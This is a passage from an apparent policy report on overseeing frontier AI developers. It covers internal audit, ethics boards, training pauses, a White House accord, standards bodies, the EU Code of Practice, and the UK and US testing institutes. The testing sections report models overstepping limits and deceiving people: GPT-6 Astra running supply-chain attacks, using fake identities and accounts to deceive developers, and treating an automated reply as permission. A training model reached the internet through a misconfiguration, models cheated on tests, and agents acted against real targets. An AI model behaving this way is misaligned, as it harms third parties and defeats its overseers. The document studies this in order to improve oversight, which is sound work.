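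Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need an internal audit function because directors depend on management for nearly everything they know about risk. He also cautioned that auditors may not understand the technology and that a clean audit can create false confidence. Internal audit can also fail because management does not act on its warnings, as happened at Barings, a British bank. Its internal auditors warned in 1994 that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, controlled both his trades and the office that recorded them. Management did not separate the two jobs, and Leeson's hidden losses of more than £800 million destroyed the bank in 1995.

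Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but the policy does not require the reviewers to be independent of management or to report to the board. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not require companies to have an internal audit function either, although the New York Stock Exchange does. Internal auditors in listed companies concentrate on financial controls, so an AI developer would have to widen their job considerably to include these reviews.

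### An ethics board that can refuse

Internal auditors can show that a company broke its own rules, but not that the rules were too weak, which an ethics board could assess. Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier have set out the choices in designing such a board, which cover its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They also consider whether its decisions should bind the company. To make them binding, the developer would have to write that power into its charter or a contract, because executives could otherwise ignore rulings they disliked.

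Advisory boards have had little protection against being dissolved or ignored. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. In 2022 the chief executive of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings, although most of the company's AI ethics board had opposed a more limited drone trial. The resignation of nine members led Axon to suspend the project, but members who resign can't advise on later ones.

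Hospitals and universities have decades of experience with committees that can block research. In the United States, a research ethics board must approve a study before researchers test a new drug on patients, and an institutional biosafety committee must approve many experiments that alter the genes of bacteria and viruses.

| | Research ethics board | Biosafety committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
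|---|---|---|---|
| Members from outside | At least one of five or more | At least two of five or more | None; it consists of internal leaders |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes | No, it recommends |
| Can management go ahead anyway? | No | Only by risking its federal research funding | Yes |

Unlike the advisory group, a research ethics board can block a study, and the hospital's director cannot override that decision. But different boards can reach different decisions about the same study. In a case that Lee Green and colleagues described in 2006, 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs submitted the same low-risk study to their local boards. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, thirty-one required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The research team spent about 4,700 hours on the approvals.

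Money can make this worse. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a risky trial of a gel for surgical patients and submitted it to three commercial ethics boards. Two rejected it and the third approved it. A company that can choose its board will be tempted to pick the most lenient one.

Biosafety committees have a patchier public record. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group campaigning against biological weapons, asked hundreds of them for their minutes and found that some seldom or never met. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has required committees to publish their minutes only since June 2025.

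An AI ethics board would probably be inconsistent too, because it would apply standards at least as vague. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, and admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Hospital boards at least see thousands of similar studies, but researchers still know little about how well they protect patients. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the American evidence in 2011 and found many studies of inconsistency and delay but none that measured protection. The case for copying these boards therefore rests mainly on their independence and their power to refuse approval.

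### What internal review did in 2026

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced looser rules for training and deploying its models. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the company could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below a danger threshold or the safeguards for that threshold were in place. It had also promised not to train models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

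Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match their protection. Neither duty applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations but did not commit to doing so.

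An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite of the company's scaling policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none, but concedes that readers could easily have believed the company was binding itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI already had a similar exception. Since April 2025, it has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

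OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the warning signs about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said its research faced significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, said teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements.

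This was real restraint, but it came after an accident. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the changes as a general tightening and not only a response to the break-in. Outsiders will be able to judge that description by comparing the new thresholds with the old ones.

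Despite the August measures, on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the company's November statement. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Researchers don't have to build a separate switch for each job, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

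OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than a pause in research, because shelving a model that is ready for customers gives up revenue directly. But OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra model, so it gave up less revenue. Holding back a model would be a harder test if a competitor had just released something better and OpenAI had nothing else to offer.

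Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run on 30 November. Amodei called it precautionary and said no particular incident had prompted it, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). This distinguishes it from OpenAI's training pauses. The delay is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's argument in February that stopping alone could make the world less safe. A likely explanation is that a six-week delay sets a leading company back much less than the open-ended pause Anthropic's old policy might have required.

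These decisions show that a frontier developer can voluntarily stop for weeks and still compete, but not that one would stop for a year or while falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats action by a single company as only a first step and wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common limits to the pace of progress. He notes that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. For example, competitors that agree to hold back products can break antitrust law, even if their reason is safety.

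### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on how companies should check their own models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

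The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including controls to keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any problems fixed;
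- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This arrangement is close to the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. The internal team could serve as a proper third line if it reported directly to the board committee. Unlike a hospital's ethics board, none of these bodies has explicit power under the accord to refuse a release.

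The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

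The text also doesn't specify how an auditor should conduct tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and that it leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit after very different tests.

The accord had no timetable for two months, until officials met the companies on 3 December and set the deadlines for internal teams, auditors and board committees. CNA reports that the companies also agreed to announce by 31 December how they will implement their internal controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors are due to start a month before the deadline for the standards they will be checking.

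## Who writes the technical standards

An auditor needs a written standard to check a company against, and the White House accord leaves companies to develop their own. A technical standard sets requirements or test methods that many organisations can use. Engineers have written such standards for boilers, cables and bridges for more than a century, and several bodies now write them for AI.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

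Most standards begin in a committee. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies propose a subject and send experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. The experts draft a text, circulate it for comment and revise it until they reach consensus, which ISO defines as no sustained opposition on important points rather than unanimity. The national bodies then vote, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process typically takes about three years from proposal to publication.

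Nobody has to follow the published standard, but law, contracts and courts can each make it hard to ignore. The EU uses law, through "harmonised" standards that the European Commission has requested, checked and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this means the authorities have to prove the product breaks the law.

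Customers can also demand a standard by contract. Card companies, for example, make shops follow the payment industry's own security standard. A government could similarly refuse to buy AI from developers that lack a particular certificate.

Finally, courts can use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. In an American case from 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A developer that followed an AI standard would therefore have useful evidence of care but could still be found liable. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies more protection. Under it, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with a recognised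 framework for managing AI risk.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A certification firm checks the records, interviews staff and returns every year. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

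The standard puts no limit on what a model may be able to do. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. The developer records the result and compares it with risk limits it chose itself. An executive accepts the risk because competitors' models are nearly as helpful. The certification firm finds a defined process, complete records and a decision by the right person, so the developer keeps its certificate and sells the model.

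Similarly, in medical devices, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company had been secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess the quality system, and it had not tested the implants.

Committees still have good reason to write standards for processes, because such standards go out of date slowly. The public would learn more about safety from a requirement that a model's safeguards withstand 100 hours of expert attack, but better attacks could make that requirement useless within a year.

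### Europe's standards committees

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight. The Commission did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management, because that standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's. For example, the British standards body BSI (2026) points out that the Act requires a strategy for legal compliance, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply.

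The first result is EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a route to compliance for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It is another process standard, and it was slow to arrive:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
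| October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes out for public comment |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve it |
| July 2026 | They publish it |
| October 2026 | The Commission lists it in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect |

The Commission made its request two months after GPT-4 was released. EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then, OpenAI had been selling Astra, which it classified as Critical in cybersecurity, for about six weeks. The risk management standard was further behind, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May.

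The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and the amending law, European Union (2026), gives late standards as one of the reasons. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus.

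None of these standards is designed for frontier models. The AI Act allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models too, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test a code of practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The closest American equivalent comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that also houses a centre for testing AI models. In January 2021 Congress passed a law ordering a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and NIST published it two years later. The framework includes no certificate, pass mark or penalty, and it groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists more than 200 suggested actions.

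Other laws can give NIST's work some legal force. The Texas defence covers companies that follow the 2024 supplement, and California requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks take account of national and international standards. NIST does not depend on AI companies for its budget, but it answers to the president. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

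The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and writing safety frameworks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum can draw on people who have run the tests they write about, which gives it more practical expertise than ISO or NIST. But its members fund it, so it is unlikely to publish a standard that one of them would fail. It also can't penalise a member that ignores its advice.

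### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet those duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). The experts included Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, and Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the ethics board proposal. They drafted the chapter over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

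A company that signs the chapter has to take these steps:

1. Write a safety framework with measurable risk levels and the safeguards that each level calls for, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model, always including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
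3. Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and go ahead with development, release or use only if they are.
5. Put safeguards in place against misuse, and protect the model from theft.
6. Give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, including the reasons for going ahead, and normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.
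7. Make particular people responsible for the risks and give them enough staff, money and computing power.
8. Report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.
9. Keep records, and publish summaries of the framework and reports where necessary.

The fourth step separates the Code from ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. But the company itself decides which risks are acceptable. The AI Office, which enforces the Act, can at least read the company's full reasoning. It will learn much less about a model the company keeps internal, since only a model going on the market requires a report.

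The phrase "state of the art" requires signatories to adopt better tests as they appear, without waiting for the Code to be amended. But developers largely determine the state of the art, so if they all test for some danger badly, the Code will require little more. The chairs' statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recommends a regular review, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. Their examples of the most advanced models in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released Astra 14 months later, well within the first two-year period.

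In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. A further company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is optional for companies that neither build models with systemic risk nor intend to, so it binds fewer companies than the list suggests. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. They still have to obey the AI Act if they offer general-purpose models in the EU, but must show their compliance in another way.

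Signing brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity.

### A federal minimum for company frameworks

American states have passed laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, but a company can comply by publishing a weak framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would address this by having a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for what the frameworks must contain. Each developer would still write its own framework.

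The rules would apply to a developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that computation, a threshold that the Code's chairs feared would soon cover hundreds of models. The regulator would adjust the American computing threshold as training became more efficient.

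Each framework would have to cover five dangers: chemical, biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each, the developer would explain how it tests, why those tests are sufficient, which results would force it to act, and when it would notify the government. It would also have to state when it would stop development or deployment. The rules would apply to internal use as well as release.

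The regulator would revise the minimum on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. It could never lower the level of safety, so Anthropic could not have loosened its policy in February 2026 if the earlier version had already become the minimum. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. A company that invents a costly safeguard might therefore keep quiet about it to avoid having to use it forever, while a leading company might promote a safeguard that its rivals can't afford.

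Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the minimum. Accredited private firms could later help check that developers follow their frameworks, at first alongside government examiners, but judging the frameworks themselves would always stay with the government. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days.

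Senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use to address a danger that the standards did not cover. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Complying with the standards would not protect a developer against lawsuits, unlike under Europe's presumption of conformity.

The blueprint answers most of the five questions well on paper, but its answer on speed is incomplete because it doesn't specify the length of the cycle. A regulator that took as long as CEN and CENELEC would have to rely on emergency orders much of the time. The blueprint also leaves open which agency would do the work, although it calls for dedicated funding and special authority to hire experts.

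### Letting industry experts draft

The boiler code is the best precedent for having industry draft technical standards. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code in 1915, states wrote it into law, and explosions became much rarer. The engineers knew which designs failed, and a legislature would have struggled to write such rules by itself.

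The same society also provides one of the clearest examples of abuse. In 1971 an executive at the dominant maker of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the code. He helped arrange a letter from the committee suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

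Critics have raised similar concerns about JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. At a meeting that month, according to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. However, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

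AI developers would be harder to keep in check than boiler makers were. Insurers paid for boiler explosions, so they employed their own engineers, who wanted strict rules. In AI, most of the experts work for the companies that would have to pay to meet a strict standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore let developers contribute to the standards but not write them. The regulator then needs staff who can recognise a weak test when a company proposes one, or it will end up copying the industry's draft. The EU Code shows that independent experts can produce a detailed text in nine months with advice from companies, but the experts left the companies to decide the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable.

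## Government institutes that test models

A regulator can recognise a weak test only if some of its staff have run tests. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced a public institute that would employ such people. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and recently renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still the more familiar name. Both institutes test unreleased models with the developers' permission.

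### Legal basis, money and mandate

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's science department. It has no statutory right to see a company's models. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee praised its expertise but found that its work depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent, according to Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and the number has since passed 100. The researchers supply evidence, and ministers decide what to do with it. Later in November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

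CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. It also has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an administration could close or reorganise it without asking Congress. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become its director. He lost the job after four days, following White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

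In June 2026, President Trump gave the most important decision about testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). Under his executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of several bodies with a consulting role. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that an earlier draft left the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, out of the consultations and that the White House added it later.

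The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

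### How a test before release works

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. AISI also has partnerships with several of these companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the early American agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, but not for public transparency about the tests.

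The developer then supplies a version of the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed, because the customer version might refuse to help with hacking and so hide what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. AISI tests the safeguards separately by attacking them. In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

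The time available for testing depends on the company. The June order allows the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised this voluntary scheme, but it did not disclose the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

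During the test, the model answers questions, attempts hacking challenges or works through a long task as an agent. The testers also need to read what it did along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that an agent might book the right flight but still make a serious mistake while doing so. AISI found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. It has also found that scores change when it lets models use more computing power, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

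The developer can use the results to fix weaknesses before release. Other government departments may also see them, and in the United States experts from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public learns what the institute chooses to publish. The developer does not have to act on the findings, and CAISI describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements".

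### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's test suite includes 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives Mythos Preview an average pass rate of 68.6% on the expert tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, scored 48.6%.

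AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In one, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, reportedly in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May. In May it also reportedly completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in about three of ten attempts. Tech Jack Solutions, which published these figures, could not check them against AISI's own text. Even if the figures are right, ten attempts are too few to show that the model improved between April and May.

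### GPT-6 Astra

AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra covered the model's behaviour as well as its ability. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, gave OpenAI's models a security test inside a simulation, and recorded whether they attacked software that the test did not cover. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

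Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI made the instructions stricter, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

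The main weakness of this experiment is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently. AISI considered it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI also based its method on earlier incidents, which makes the method less useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour.

On 1 December AISI published a harder test of ability, a cyber range called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The model had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help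 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

A real attack would be harder in some ways. No human defenders were watching the network, and AISI had disabled some of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The results therefore show what the models could do once inside a network, but give little evidence of whether they could have broken in themselves.

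### Whether the tests changed a release

There is no public evidence that AISI's findings changed the decision to release either model. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations when AISI published its April results. OpenAI based its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on its own investigation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in this investigation, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of a well-protected operating system. AISI published its evaluation of the model more than three weeks after the rollout began.

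AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. OpenAI may have received the findings privately and adjusted its safeguards, but outsiders would not necessarily know. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter safeguards.

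The tests had a clearer effect on people who defend networks. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Mythos Preview also helped persuade the White House to consider reviewing models before release. The US administration itself ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability, which neither institute could have done.

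### Who tests in other high-risk industries

Other industries have divided this work between public and private bodies for decades. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection systems, nearly all of them American, including those for civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It splits each inspection into designing the check, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio device security, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the firms.

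Public bodies did more of the work in industries with few companies. They also did more where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or companies' claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a procedure for AI:

1. Judge how critical each check is, using those four features of the risk and the information.
2. Where a check is less critical, ask who already has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them.
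3. Assign each part of the check to a suitable body.

They conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could check a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers, under public oversight. A country as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. If CAISI spent its whole budget on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ 40 people and would have nothing left for computing.

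Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they observed who does the work and did not measure how well it protects people. In their aviation example, heavy public involvement did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf, and investigators criticised its oversight of Boeing after the crashes.

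### The case for and against public testers

Government institutes can test models using secrets that a government would not share with a company. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, requires knowing which answers are correct. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of Zero Energy.

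Government testers also have no fees to lose if they criticise a model, but they need the company's permission to test the next one, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Legislators can question them in public, though this works only if the testers have results to show. In August, members of Congress asked why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports.

Political direction is a serious danger for CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry, while others hope the connection will bring CAISI more money and influence. AISI is also open to political direction because it answers to ministers. In February 2025 the British government changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security" and said the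 institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Pay is another difficulty, because a government salary can't compete with shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Burns accepted the lower pay and lost the job anyway, which will probably discourage others from taking such jobs.

Even a well-staffed institute struggles to develop tests as quickly as models improve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try.

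Testing can also cause harm. In July AISI gave several models a hacking challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI published an account of the incident and ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

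Of the five questions, the institutes do best on what they can see. They get early access to models, and to versions with weakened safeguards, that most outsiders never receive, but only when a company decides to submit a model. They can't enter the company's offices to look for other models. Neither institute can stop a release, and a developer that withdrew from its agreement or ignored a finding would break no law. Both have public funding, though AISI's is far more adequate.

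The House of Commons committee wants Parliament to create legal powers of access to models. Under its proposal, a separate regulator could delay or prohibit a release, and AISI would provide the technical evidence. This would let AISI's researchers keep working closely with developers without having to punish them. Some American proposals would instead build a regulator around CAISI or give such institutes licensing powers, which would first require a much larger staff and a director who stays in the job.

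## Outside evaluators who work inside the company

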